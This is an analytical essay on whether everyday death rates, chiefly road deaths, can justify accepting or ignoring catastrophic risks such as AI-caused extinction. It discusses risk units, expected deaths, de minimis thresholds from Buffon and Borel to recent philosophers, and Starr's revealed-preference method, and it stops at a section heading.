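# Everyday deaths as a yardstick for catastrophic risks that have not happened

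## The argument from everyday deaths, and the terms it uses

The argument from everyday deaths is a way of judging a catastrophe that has not happened by comparing it with a familiar cause of death, usually road crashes. Crashes kill a great many people every year, yet nearly everyone still uses the roads. Some people conclude that they can accept the risk of the catastrophe too, or that it deserves little of their attention, especially if it has never killed anyone.

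The engineer Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, makes the comparison in the form of a sales pitch. He offers the reader an invention that kills about 39,000 Americans a year, some 7,000 of whom were merely walking near it. Anyone would turn it down, he writes, and yet everyone has already said yes, because the invention is the car. He takes the idea from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who used to offer first-year law students a gift from a malevolent god: a more pleasant life, at the price of a thousand young lives a year. Nearly all of them refused, and Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile. Wittasek's own moral is that any technology would fail if its sellers described only its harms. It is easy to go a step further and say that people who accepted the car at such a price have no business balking at AI, whose predicted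 catastrophe has killed nobody. (Calabresi's question also works in the other direction. A student might decide that the car was a bad bargain.)

### The road figures

Wittasek's 39,000 is the American count of traffic deaths for 2024. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) projected in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) that 36,640 people died in traffic crashes in 2025, down 6.7 per cent from 39,254 the year before. The agency counts anyone who dies within 30 days of a crash involving a motor vehicle on a public road. In November 2026, in *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, it estimated 16,750 deaths for January to June 2026, 2.5 per cent below the same months of 2025. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 18,460 for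 the same half-year, about a tenth more. That difference matters very little in arguments about catastrophe, where the disputed estimates lie much further apart.

The World Health Organization (WHO) put the number of road deaths worldwide in 2025 at 1.16 million in *Road deaths fall by 21% globally* (2026). The 21 per cent in the title is the fall in deaths per head of population since 2011. The number of deaths fell by only 9 per cent, as the road-safety charity iRAP reports in *WHO new data*. The WHO fact sheet *Road traffic injuries* (2026) still gives an older figure of about 1.19 million deaths a year, and estimates that 92 per cent of road deaths happen in low- and middle-income countries.

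There is no single "rate that society accepts" for road deaths. NHTSA's projections for 2025 range from 0.47 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico, and the national rate has varied between 1.08 and 1.38 since 2014. Anyone who uses road deaths as a yardstick therefore has to specify the place and year.

### One toll in four units

The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) gives a U.S. population of 341.8 million on 1 July 2025.

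The *individual annual risk* is the probability that a given person dies of a given cause within a year. For an average American on the roads it is

36,640 ÷ 341,800,000 ≈ 0.000107, or about 1 in 9,300.

This figure is an average over people who drive all day and people who seldom leave the house. The same calculation for the whole world, with a little over eight billion people, gives roughly 1 in 7,000.

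A *micromort* is a one-in-a-million chance of death, so a risk of 0.000107 a year is 107 micromorts a year, or about 0.3 a day. NHTSA's rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles is roughly one death per 91 million miles, or about a one-in-a-million chance of a death for every 91 miles a vehicle travels. The count includes passengers and pedestrians, so this is not quite the driver's own risk.

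*Lifetime risk* takes an assumption. Suppose that a person would otherwise live for 80 years and that the rate stays where it was in 2025. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − 0.000107, and the chance of getting through all 80 is that number multiplied by itself 80 times. The lifetime risk is what remains:

1 − (1 − 0.000107)⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0085, or about 1 in 117.

Most people would find a lifetime risk of 1 in 117 much more alarming than a yearly risk of 1 in 9,300, and a daily risk of 0.3 micromorts hardly alarming at all. All three figures describe the same danger, so comparing one risk in daily units with another in lifetime units is useless.

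*Expected deaths* are calculated by multiplying the number of deaths in each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome, then adding the results. For road crashes, this gives the actual toll, 341.8 million people times a 0.000107 chance of death each. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why the measure works so well there. If a region can expect 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 with optional ones, about 100 more people will die each year if belts are optional, because crashes are so numerous that chance variations largely cancel out. The measure is less useful for a single choice between a 0.001 probability of an event that kills 50 people and a 0.1 probability of an event that kills one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but someone who picks the lower figure does not know that fewer people will die, and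 Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by expected deaths when such a choice stands alone. He allows that a government can pool many such decisions under one rule, so that good and bad luck even out across them. He also holds that this pooling has an absolute limit, and that nuclear war lies beyond it.

Treating the road toll as a single event shows the difference. A catastrophe that would kill every American at once, and has a 1 in 9,300 chance of happening in any year, carries the same annual and lifetime risk for each person as the roads do. Its expected deaths are also the same, at 36,640 a year, so in the most literal sense it is "no more dangerous than driving". But it would kill nobody in nearly every year, and 341.8 million people in the year it happened.

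### The premises, and the reverse argument

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows, with *r* for the rate at which people die on the roads:

1. Society accepts road deaths at rate *r*.
2. The catastrophe carries a risk no greater than *r*, or it has no record at all.
3. Whoever accepts a risk of size *r* should accept any risk that is no greater.
4. So society should accept the catastrophe's risk, or give it little weight.

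Each step can be challenged. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, disputes the acceptance of road deaths: "All road deaths are preventable and none are acceptable." Hansson's distinction between *accepted* and *acceptable* helps here, because people can live with a level of risk whether or not they ought to. A neutral term such as *tolerated risk* describes their behaviour and leaves open whether they should live with that risk.

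Most of the disagreement over AI concerns the claim about the catastrophe's size. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals its probability. Spread evenly over ten years, 10 per cent comes to about 1 per cent a year, or some 10,500 micromorts. That is about a hundred times the American road risk, so the comparison with the roads fails on Hubinger's figure.

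Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, rejects all such figures. He calls them prophecies that rest on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. This is a serious criticism, but it also applies to the argument from everyday deaths. Claiming that extinction poses no greater risk than American roads means forecasting that its probability over the next decade is below about 0.1 per cent. Someone who thinks that nobody can estimate the probability of extinction cannot also know that it is under one in a thousand. Vermeer and his colleagues themselves wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

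The second premise also says that the catastrophe has no record. In The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a writer who practised hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles says that a lifetime of predicted extinctions has left him a little sceptical of the new one, though he adds that this is changing. Many people will share his scepticism. But the lack of a record doesn't show that the third premise applies, because that premise covers only risks no greater than *r*, and the size of a risk without a record is unknown. The argument needs a further premise, that whatever has never happened is less likely than dying on the road, and this premise has to be argued for separately.

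Under the third premise, only a risk's size matters. Hansson uses the term "sheer size fallacy" for inferring that a risk should be accepted because a larger one is accepted. "Size" is also ambiguous. Hansson lists five technical senses of the word "risk", among them the probability of an unwanted event and the expected value of its harm, and people can easily use one sense for the roads and another for the catastrophe. Suppose an event that would kill a tenth of the population has a 1 in 930 chance of happening this year. Each person's chance of dying in it is then about 1 in 9,300, the same as on the road. Someone who compares the chance of the *event* with a driver's chance of *death* will think the event is ten times worse than driving.

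People who fear catastrophes use the same road figures for the opposite purpose:

1. Society pays to reduce road deaths.
2. The catastrophe is a larger risk than the roads.
3. Whoever pays to reduce a risk should pay at least as much to reduce a larger one.
4. So society should pay at least as much to reduce the risk of the catastrophe.

The value of a statistical life is economists' measure of what people pay for small cuts in risk, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) multiplies a small cut in risk by the number of people affected, without using prices. Gowers, who joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, reasons that if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, the effort is surely worth making, since the expected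 number of lives saved is over eight million. That is about seven years of road deaths worldwide at WHO's figure for 2025.

Gowers's sentence depends on its "if". Road safety has a long record of measures that work. According to WHO, a good motorcycle helmet cuts the risk of death in a crash more than sixfold, and ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021. Measures to prevent extinction have no comparable record. Spending on a larger risk is a better use of money only if it reduces that risk, which the reverse argument takes for granted. Like the argument it reverses, it also assumes that the size of a risk alone determines its priority, so a critic who objects to that assumption when people use it to dismiss a catastrophe should object here too.

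### Two jobs for one comparison

People call road deaths a "reference class" for catastrophes, but they use the term in two senses. Strictly, a *reference class* is a set of past cases whose frequency is used to estimate the probability of a new case. Past wars are a candidate reference class for the next war, though anyone who fears a new kind of war will say it belongs in a different set. Past car crashes are an excellent reference class for future ones. They show that the chance of a crash killing everybody is practically nil, but they don't help estimate how likely an engineered pathogen or an AI system is to do so.

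Everyday deaths can also be used to set a standard. A *comparison risk* is a familiar risk that people use to judge whether another risk is acceptable, which requires already having an estimate of the new risk. In *Death by AI*, the psychologist Paul Bloom recommends such comparisons for deaths that involve AI. He argues that driverless taxis should be judged by how they compare with the alternatives, not by whether they ever kill anyone, just as a car buyer compares the safety record of a Honda Civic with those of its rivals. This seems right for taxis, because a passenger chooses between one with a driver and one without, and the safer choice means fewer deaths. But nobody has to choose between a year of road deaths and a small chance of extinction. Accepting the risk of extinction does not prevent any road deaths, so Bloom's reason for comparing does not apply, and someone who wants to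 use road deaths as the standard for catastrophes needs a different reason.

In conversation, a tally of past deaths is easy to confuse with an estimate of risk. "Far more people die on the roads than from AI" compares deaths so far, and it would have been just as true the day before a catastrophe, but it sounds like an estimate of how dangerous AI is.

### Discounting a risk and accepting it

*Discounting* an outcome means giving it less weight in a decision. People discount catastrophes on three grounds: low probability, lack of precedent and distance in time. Only the first two are at issue here. The argument compares road deaths with a catastrophe that could come just as soon, and Hubinger and Vermeer disagree about the coming decade, so the disputed question of whether a death in 2150 counts for less than a death this year does not arise.

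Expected deaths already take account of low probability. Gowers's figure of eight million is more than eight billion deaths multiplied by a probability of 0.001, so anyone who reduces it again because 0.001 is small has counted the improbability twice. There may be good reasons to give very small probabilities less than proportional weight, or no weight, but their smallness alone is not one of them. An example from Hansson suggests that a remote possibility we can otherwise reasonably ignore deserves attention when a great deal depends on it. A man checks a revolver, finds it empty and says that he knows it is unloaded. Somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, and he reasonably refuses.

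The lack of precedent for a catastrophe may be evidence that it is improbable. The estimate of its probability should then already include that evidence, which gives no further reason to discount the risk. Lack of precedent may instead mean that nobody can make a decent estimate. Hansson explains that decision theorists speak of decisions under *risk* when the probabilities are known and under *uncertainty* when they are unknown or too imprecise. The probabilities of road deaths are about as close to known as any outside games of chance. An unprecedented catastrophe is a case of uncertainty, and not knowing its probability is no reason to conclude that the probability is low.

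The argument's conclusion also combines two verdicts, "accept the risk" and "give it little weight", and a person can reach one without the other. Accepting a risk means leaving it in place and carrying on with whatever causes it. Giving it little weight means letting it count for little in deciding what to do, what to spend and what to study. A patient who agrees to a dangerous operation accepts the risk after giving it a great deal of weight. Someone who throws out a tin of soup a week past its date gives the danger almost no weight but still declines to accept it, because another tin costs very little.

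Road deaths are like the operation. People keep driving, while NHTSA tracks deaths month by month and UN member states have adopted a target of halving road deaths and serious injuries by 2030. If society ought to treat a catastrophe as it treats the roads, it should tolerate the risk and work hard to reduce it. "Little weight" would follow only if society gave road deaths little weight, and it does not. The comparison does support the milder conclusion that the mere possibility of a catastrophe does not show that everything else should give way to preventing it. A driver on a vital errand does not spend every penny on avoiding a crash, even though a crash would end the errand. But the fact that people drive does not show how much society should spend on prevention, within the very wide range between next to nothing and everything.

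## Everyday death rates as a threshold for ignoring a risk

Governments and drivers pay attention to road deaths, so these are a poor model for a danger that deserves little attention. But people do ignore some chances of dying. Hardly anyone in good health worries about dying within the next day, although a few of them do die. If reasonable people ignore that chance, perhaps they can also ignore a catastrophe that is even less likely. This version of the argument, which is about 250 years old, goes further than the comparison with traffic because it would set a probability below which nobody has to think about a risk.

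### Buffon's man of 56

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon published the argument in 1777. Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, give what they believe is the first complete translation. Buffon chose the fear of death as his unit for measuring hopes and fears because it affects people more than any other. He then looked for a chance of death that frightens nobody. According to his mortality tables, the odds were 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live for more than a day. Buffon reasoned that a healthy man of that age, who has a mature mind and plenty of experience, does not fear dying in the next 24 hours. He concluded that such a small probability could not justify any other hope or fear either. He rounded the figure and treated every probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero.

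Buffon tried the rule on a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks. He says a man who buys a single ticket has no hope of winning. If the man insists on hoping, and buys a ticket in a similar lottery every day, Buffon suggests betting him at even odds that he will die before he wins. The odds are about right, but the bet undermines the rule. If the daily chances of winning and dying were both really zero, the man would never win or die, and nobody could settle the bet. If his risk of death stayed where it was at age 56, he would win or die after about 14 years on average.

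A threshold can be useful. Buffon applied his to a famous puzzle, the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads. He wins one écu if that happens on the first toss, two on the second and four on the third, with the prize doubling on each further toss. Each possible length of game adds half an écu to his expected winnings (½ × 1, then ¼ × 2, then ⅛ × 4), and since the game has no maximum length, the expected winnings are infinite. Yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. Leaving out every outcome with a probability below 1 in 10,000 reduces the sum to thirteen terms, worth 6.5 écus. (Buffon also held that extra money is worth less the more a person has.) When he had a child play 2,048 games, the winnings averaged 4.91 écus. The threshold removes the tiny probabilities of enormous prizes that make the expected winnings infinite, and it would also remove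 a tiny probability of an enormous disaster.

Buffon had put the idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, and he prints Bernoulli's reply of 19 March 1762 in a footnote. Bernoulli liked the method but disputed the number. He argued that mortality tables include people who are already ill and do fear dying, while the healthy people who feel no fear have a much lower risk, so he thought the principle implied a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Buffon granted that the odds for a strong and healthy man might be a little better than 10,000 to 1, but thought it hardly necessary to go as far as 100,000. He said that the difference changed none of his main conclusions, although a factor of ten is large. Bernoulli's objection applies to any threshold based on an average death rate, because the threshold depends on whom the average covers.

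Buffon himself raised another objection. When a friend entrusts us with a large sum of money, we write a note about it the same day, as though the chance of our sudden death did count for something. He answers that we write the note out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, and that people often do more for others than for themselves. This doesn't rescue the rule, because the note reassures the owner largely by guarding against the holder's death, and if the chance of that death counted for nothing, so would the reassurance. The better explanation is that the note takes a minute to write and without it the friend could lose a fortune. A probability too small to bother about for our own sake can be worth acting on when the precaution takes little effort and someone else would bear the loss. A government deciding what to do about a catastrophe is in much the same position as the holder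 of the deposit.

He also considered the complaint that hope and fear are feelings and need not follow probabilities. He answered that he was measuring the *reasons* for these feelings, which a wise man judges by probability alone. But his only evidence for the threshold was that a certain man feels no fear. The historian Edward Gibbon attacked this step in *Memoirs of my life and writings*. Gibbon agreed that people ignore the chance of dying within the day, but added that "our courage is the effect of thoughtlessness, rather than of reflection". He imagined a public lottery to choose somebody for immediate death, with our name on one of the ten thousand tickets, and asked whether we would be completely at ease.

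Most of us would not be calm about the lottery, although the odds of dying are almost the same as on an ordinary morning at 56. Someone could reply that we ought to be calmer about it. That reply does not answer Gibbon's objection, because he denies that our calm in the morning comes from having considered the risk. If we are calm because we are not thinking about death, our calm is not evidence of how much thought the risk deserves.

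The choice of a single day is arbitrary too. Suppose that a person runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 every day for a year. The chance of dying at some point in the year is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.036, or about 1 in 28.

The same danger is about 1 in 240,000 per hour. Buffon could have derived almost any threshold from the death rate of a 56-year-old man by choosing a different period, and a man who never worries about dying today may still be wise to make a will this year. Repeated exposure to a small risk is much more serious when the risk is a catastrophe. A society that faced a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of extinction, and ignored it each day as too small to matter, would have about a 97 per cent chance of being extinct within a century.

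### Borel's Parisian and the population of the world

In the twentieth century, the French mathematician Émile Borel used the risk of dying on the roads to set a threshold below which a probability could be ignored, though safety was not his main concern. He relied on an older idea, now called Cournot's principle, that an event with a very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer and Vovk (2006) trace this idea in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. Borel and several of his French colleagues used it to connect the mathematics of probability with the world. A theory that supplies only probabilities never rules anything out, so no observation can strictly contradict it. But if scientists treat a sufficiently improbable event as impossible, and then see it happen, they can reject the theory that made it so improbable.

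Borel used traffic deaths to decide how small a probability must be before people can ignore it. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website that answers creationist arguments, describes his method because creationists had cited a "Borel's law" as proof that life could not have begun by chance. Borel himself thought that probability too complex to calculate. Before the Second World War, traffic in Paris killed about one person in a million. This must be a daily rate, because a yearly one would make pre-war Paris about a hundred times safer than American roads are now. Borel treated one in a million as negligible on the "human scale". He divided this by the world's population, which he rounded to a billion, to get 10⁻¹⁵ for the "terrestrial scale". For the "cosmic scale" he went down to 10⁻⁵⁰, after counting stars and the observations that people could make of them.

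If each of a billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying, about a thousand of them will die. If each has a chance of 10⁻¹⁵, the chance that anyone in the world dies is about one in a million. So by dividing by population, Borel applied the Parisian's threshold to humanity as a whole. This makes sense only if a population should take seriously some risks that each of its members may ignore.

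With today's population of about eight billion, a risk of one in a million a day gives

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 deaths a day.

That is about two and a half times the number of people who now die on the world's roads. Each person could reasonably ignore the risk when going out, but a health ministry that ignored it would be negligent. If each person's daily risk were 10⁻¹⁵, one person would die about every 340 years.

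In a larger population, at least one death from separate accidents is more likely, but a single catastrophe that kills everyone is no more likely, though it would kill more people. A rule based on probability alone would therefore treat the extinction of eight billion people the same as an equally likely death of one person.

Borel's law is a rule about what to expect. We can sensibly expect that a one-in-a-million catastrophe will not happen tomorrow, just as a householder can be confident that his house won't burn down tonight and still insure it. Borel also wrote that the certainty we require varies between science and everyday life, so he did not claim that a single cut-off suits every purpose.

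### The de minimis principle

Risk managers describe a risk as *de minimis* if it is too small to consider, after the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Some regulators use numerical thresholds for such risks. The philosophers Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that such thresholds have no place in rational decision-making. They distinguish ignoring a risk from accepting it, because an analyst who applies the de minimis principle excludes the risk before weighing anything.

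The principle comes in two forms. The philosopher Martin Peterson defines a de minimis risk by its *probability* alone, however bad the outcome. Joseph Fiksel, writing about regulation in 1985, used its *expected value*, which also depends on severity. The difference may matter more for catastrophes than for small harms. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing eight billion people has a minute probability but eight expected deaths, so someone could ignore it under Peterson's definition and have to consider it under Fiksel's. Lundgren and Stefánsson believe that their objections defeat both forms.

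Peterson had already rejected three ways of setting the threshold. One, which resembles Buffon's and Borel's method, is to ignore a man-made risk if it is no more probable than the same kind of risk in nature. Peterson objects that some natural risks, such as radon, a radioactive gas, are far from negligible, and that many man-made risks have no natural counterpart. In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, the philosopher Martin Smith reports a further complaint about thresholds based on the background risks of daily life. Those risks vary with time and place, and people do not always ignore them. Road deaths, to give a small example, vary from one American state to another.

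Another proposal is to ignore a harm if nobody could ever establish that it had happened. Peterson answers with an example from Hansson, in which three substances each add half a percentage point to a person's risk of death. Suppose a thousand people are exposed to each substance. If their initial risk was practically zero, five people die and everyone knows why. If it was 1 per cent, about 15 die instead of ten, and statisticians can detect the excess without knowing which five died of the substance. If it was 10 per cent, about 105 die instead of 100, and ordinary chance variation hides the difference. Each substance has killed five people, so it would be strange to ignore only the one whose effect cannot be detected.

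The simplest proposal is to set the threshold at a specific number, such as a lifetime risk of one in a million. Its supporters then have to explain why a risk of 1.00001 in a million should be treated differently. Peterson's own solution is a vague limit. He thinks that nobody can say exactly where "negligible" begins, just as nobody can say how many hairs make a man no longer bald, but that some risks, such as a lifetime risk of one in a trillion, are clearly negligible.

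### Counting one risk at a time

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even one in a trillion is small only if there are few enough people. In a world of 10²⁰ inhabitants, a lifetime risk of that size would kill a hundred million. A lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 is far higher, but in a community of 100 people it means only about a 1 per cent chance of a single death. The threshold therefore has to depend on context, especially on how many people bear the risk. Borel's scales already allowed for this. But someone then has to decide which people to count, and Lundgren and Stefánsson think every answer causes problems.

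Suppose a new chemical gives each inhabitant of a country of ten million a one-in-a-million chance of death. Officials in a town of 10,000 calculate that the chance of anyone in the town dying from it is about 1 per cent, and they decide to ignore the risk. Officials in the country's other 999 towns, all the same size, do the same. Together they have ignored about ten expected deaths. If the deaths are independent, the chance that the chemical kills nobody in the country is about 1 in 22,000, so the officials have used a principle meant for trivial risks to ignore a death that is practically certain.

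Officials should therefore consider the whole country together. But the same trick works with years and chemicals as well as towns. To apply the threshold properly, a regulator has to include people who will be exposed to the chemical in future, and the other chemicals that later regulators can be expected to allow. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that ordinary people, with limited information and ability to calculate, cannot do this. Even a perfect reasoner might not be able to if the future is still open. And if officials may count however they like, they can reach opposite conclusions about the same chemical.

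Smith shows that the trouble can arise inside a single house. A man wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. One in 10,000 houses like his has asbestos in the walls, and half of these contain blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally harmful. Suppose he may ignore any risk below 1 in 15,000. The chance of releasing blue asbestos is 1 in 20,000, as is the chance of releasing brown, so he may ignore each, but the chance of releasing asbestos of either kind is 1 in 10,000, which he may not ignore. If he distinguishes outcomes by the exact quantity and chemical composition of the dust, every outcome of drilling falls below the threshold, including all the harmless ones, and he has nothing left on which to base a decision.

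People can split the risk of a global catastrophe by cause, though not by town, since if the world has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending this year, so does every town in it. Suppose there were a hundred independent ways for civilisation to end, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. Anyone with a threshold slightly above 1 in 10,000 could take them one at a time and ignore them all, although together they would have about a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation in a year and a 63 per cent chance over a century. People make the same mistake when they ask for detailed stories of how a disaster would unfold and dismiss each one as far-fetched. The hundred causes are hypothetical, and the real total risk may be very small, but finding out requires estimating it, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

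Lundgren and Stefánsson's second argument is against versions of the principle that let people ignore small risks completely. In their example, an analyst has to rank two playground paints by their health risks. The paints are identical except that one can cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If that risk falls below the threshold, the analyst has to call the paints equally good. But the safe paint is plainly better, because it does at least as well whatever happens and does better if a child with the condition comes to play. Decision theorists say that it *state-wise dominates* the other paint. A small risk can be worth removing when nothing has to be given up to remove it, as Buffon's example of the deposit had already suggested.

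### Ignoring risks to save effort

The most natural defence of a threshold is that people have limited time. The legal scholar Matthew Adler suggested in 2007 that the time and effort saved on decisions might justify some version of the principle, though he noted that nobody had yet justified any particular version. On this view, an ideal reasoner would not need a threshold, but people can use one as a shortcut. Jeryl Mumpower pointed out in the 1980s that the shortcut may even give the right answer, because a full cost-benefit analysis might also recommend leaving tiny risks alone if they are sufficiently more expensive to eliminate than larger ones.

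Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that the shortcut saves no work, because using it properly requires the sum over the whole population that nobody can do. Their objection sets too high a standard for everyday life. In an example of Smith's, a man who is missing an ingredient for dinner drives to the shops without considering whether he might kill someone on the way. His habit will occasionally mislead him, as any shortcut will, but it can still be worth having if the time it saves outweighs the harm from its mistakes. This defence is weakest when the possible mistake is enormous. Ignoring a catastrophic risk might save analysts a few years of work, but billions of people could die if they were wrong.

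The risk researchers Terje Aven and Azadeh Seif defended the principle in 2021 as a tool for practical risk analysis, and Stefánsson and Lundgren responded in 2022 with *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* A knowledge threshold would allow people to ignore a small probability only if they had good grounds for the figure. The 2020 paper illustrates how grounds can differ with two coins, one known to be fair and the other with either two heads or two tails. The probability of heads is one half for both, but we have much better grounds for that figure with the fair coin. Lundgren and Stefánsson argued in the same paper that requiring good grounds does not answer their objections, because the problem of the towns arises again at every level of confidence for which someone sets a threshold.

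That seems right about chemicals, but a knowledge condition would make a large practical difference for unprecedented catastrophes. Someone who accepts the condition can still ignore the risk from Parisian traffic, because Borel had good figures for it, but cannot ignore an unprecedented catastrophe merely because it seems improbable.

### Smith's threshold of abnormality

Smith defends ignoring risks for a different reason. He argues that even a reasoner with unlimited time may go wrong by taking everything into account. Suppose that a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you cannot quite rule it out. If there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, and the strike would kill several billion people, then keeping your wallet leads to several deaths in expectation. Under standard expected utility theory,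 you should choose the option with the best probability-weighted average outcome, so apparently you must hand the wallet over. Arguing that one in a billion is too high does not help much, because a larger threatened harm can always make up for a lower probability.

A probability threshold would solve the problem of the stranger, but Smith rejects it because of the asbestos problem and a lottery much like Gibbon's. Somebody puts one marked ticket in a barrel of blanks and draws at random. If the marked ticket comes out, an innocent person dies. With enough blanks, this risk is lower than the risk of killing someone while driving to the pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache. Most people would make the drive without considering a fatal crash. Smith thinks nobody may run the lottery without considering the death, however many blanks the barrel contains.

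Smith explains the difference by *abnormality*. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A late bus is abnormal because something must have delayed it, such as a breakdown or roadworks. A fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy is abnormal too, because the brakes must have failed, the driver fainted, or something similar happened. An opponent at poker having the better hand needs no special explanation, and neither does drawing the marked ticket, which could come out as easily as any other. Smith proposes that people may ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes and should weigh the rest by probability in the usual way.

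This also solves the asbestos problem. "Blue or brown" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal colour, so nobody can make a risk ignorable by splitting it in two. But the same rule creates a problem that Smith leaves unresolved. After an earthquake, 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so the failure of any particular one would be abnormal. By Smith's rule, the failure of *at least one* is no less abnormal, and a prospective tenant may be entitled to ignore it. Yet if each support had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the roof would have an 18 per cent chance of falling. A large nuclear arsenal poses the same problem if an accident with any one weapon could start a war.

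In *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) renew their criticism, pointing out that the playground paint is still a problem if the children's condition is abnormal instead of merely rare. They add that some abnormal diseases, such as the hormonal disorder Addison's disease, are cheap to treat and dangerous to ignore. Sometimes the worst outcomes are also the most abnormal. Extreme levels of radon are both more unusual and more harmful than ordinary ones, so a threshold of abnormality could exclude the most dangerous cases first.

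Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* offers a tie-break for the paint case. If two options are equal once abnormal outcomes are excluded, the chooser can include those outcomes again and compare expected utilities. Smith replies to the disease and radon cases that abnormality depends on the evidence. A patient's symptoms would need explaining if the patient did *not* have the disease. High radon in a sample of building material needs no special explanation if all we know is that levels are low on average, but it would need one if the material had already passed a thorough test.

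These are good replies, but they leave a lot to judgment, and pandemics show how much can depend on that judgment. Lundgren and Stefánsson remark that Covid-19 was abnormal when it happened but has since become normal, which suggests that Smith's threshold would have let people ignore it until it arrived. Smith's reply does not discuss this example. He could say that earlier pandemics were part of the evidence, so a new one needed less explanation than an event without precedent. Someone who fears an unprecedented catastrophe could likewise point to a known mechanism that might cause it. The argument would then be about that mechanism, and the number of road deaths would be irrelevant.

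Smith accepts that his theory allows people to ignore some extreme outcomes, and he considers this a merit. In an example he takes from the philosopher Dylan Balfour, a shopper is choosing between two grocers. The road to one of them runs past diplomatic buildings, so driving there carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. If the shopper counts this possibility, it could outweigh the prices and the length of the drive. Smith is surely right that the shopper may ignore it. But he also insists that a risk is de minimis only for a particular decision and on particular evidence. A government deciding how many missiles to keep ready for launch faces a different decision with different evidence, so the shopper's case does not justify it in ignoring the risk of nuclear war.

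## What tolerating road deaths does and does not show

If no death rate marks the point at which people may ignore a catastrophe, the argument from everyday deaths must rest on its first premise, that society accepts road deaths. The evidence is mostly that people buy cars and pay taxes for highways, and that no leading politician proposes closing the roads, although more than 36,000 Americans died on them in 2025. Engineers and psychologists argued in the 1960s and 1970s over whether such behaviour amounts to acceptance. Many of them were thinking of nuclear power, which had fierce opponents but very few recorded deaths.

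### Reading acceptance from accident records

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks society already runs to work out how much risk it accepts. Economists call this method *revealed preference* because it uses what people do to infer what they want. Starr believed that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and harm "by trial, error and subsequent corrective steps". If so, the accident record of an established technology shows how much danger people will accept for a given benefit, and planners can use that record to judge a new technology.

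He measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure. Benefit was harder to measure. For activities that people choose, such as skiing, he used the average amount that each participant spends, and for those they can hardly avoid he used the contribution to a person's income. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a head by estimating how much smaller the national product would be without it. Plotting risk against benefit, he found that people seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about a thousand times as great as involuntary ones. He also found that acceptable risk *R* rose roughly with the third power of the benefit *B*:

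*R* ∝ *B*³

On this formula, if one activity is worth twice as much as another, people will accept eight times the risk.

Starr's third suggestion was that people use the death rate from disease as a psychological yardstick for other dangers. As more Americans travelled by car, the risk per hour fell until it levelled off slightly below the risk from disease. Since almost everyone was using cars by then, he thought this level probably reflected society's true judgment about acceptable risk. This view is very nearly the first premise of the argument from everyday deaths.

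How close the risk of driving is to the risk of disease depends on the unit. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association published a manual for plant managers that reprints some American death rates from around Starr's time. In a year, 9,000 people in every million died of all causes, mostly disease, and 210 died in motor accidents. Measured per year, all causes together were about 43 times as deadly as traffic. If the average person spent an hour a day on the road, dividing 210 by 365 hours gives about 0.6 deaths per million hours on the road, while dividing 9,000 by the 8,760 hours in a year gives about 1.0 per million hours of life. The same deaths now give two similar rates. Because the rates are close only when traffic deaths are divided by hours on the road, it is hard to believe that motorists had settled on a level of danger that matches disease.

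Starr claimed less for his results than others did. In January 1970 he wrote to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised the paper in a newspaper column, that he had described the past balance between benefit and risk and had not tried to advocate standards for the future. He called the analysis approximate and exploratory. On that reading, his figures cannot show that anyone who accepts road deaths should also accept a catastrophic risk.

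### What became of the cubic law

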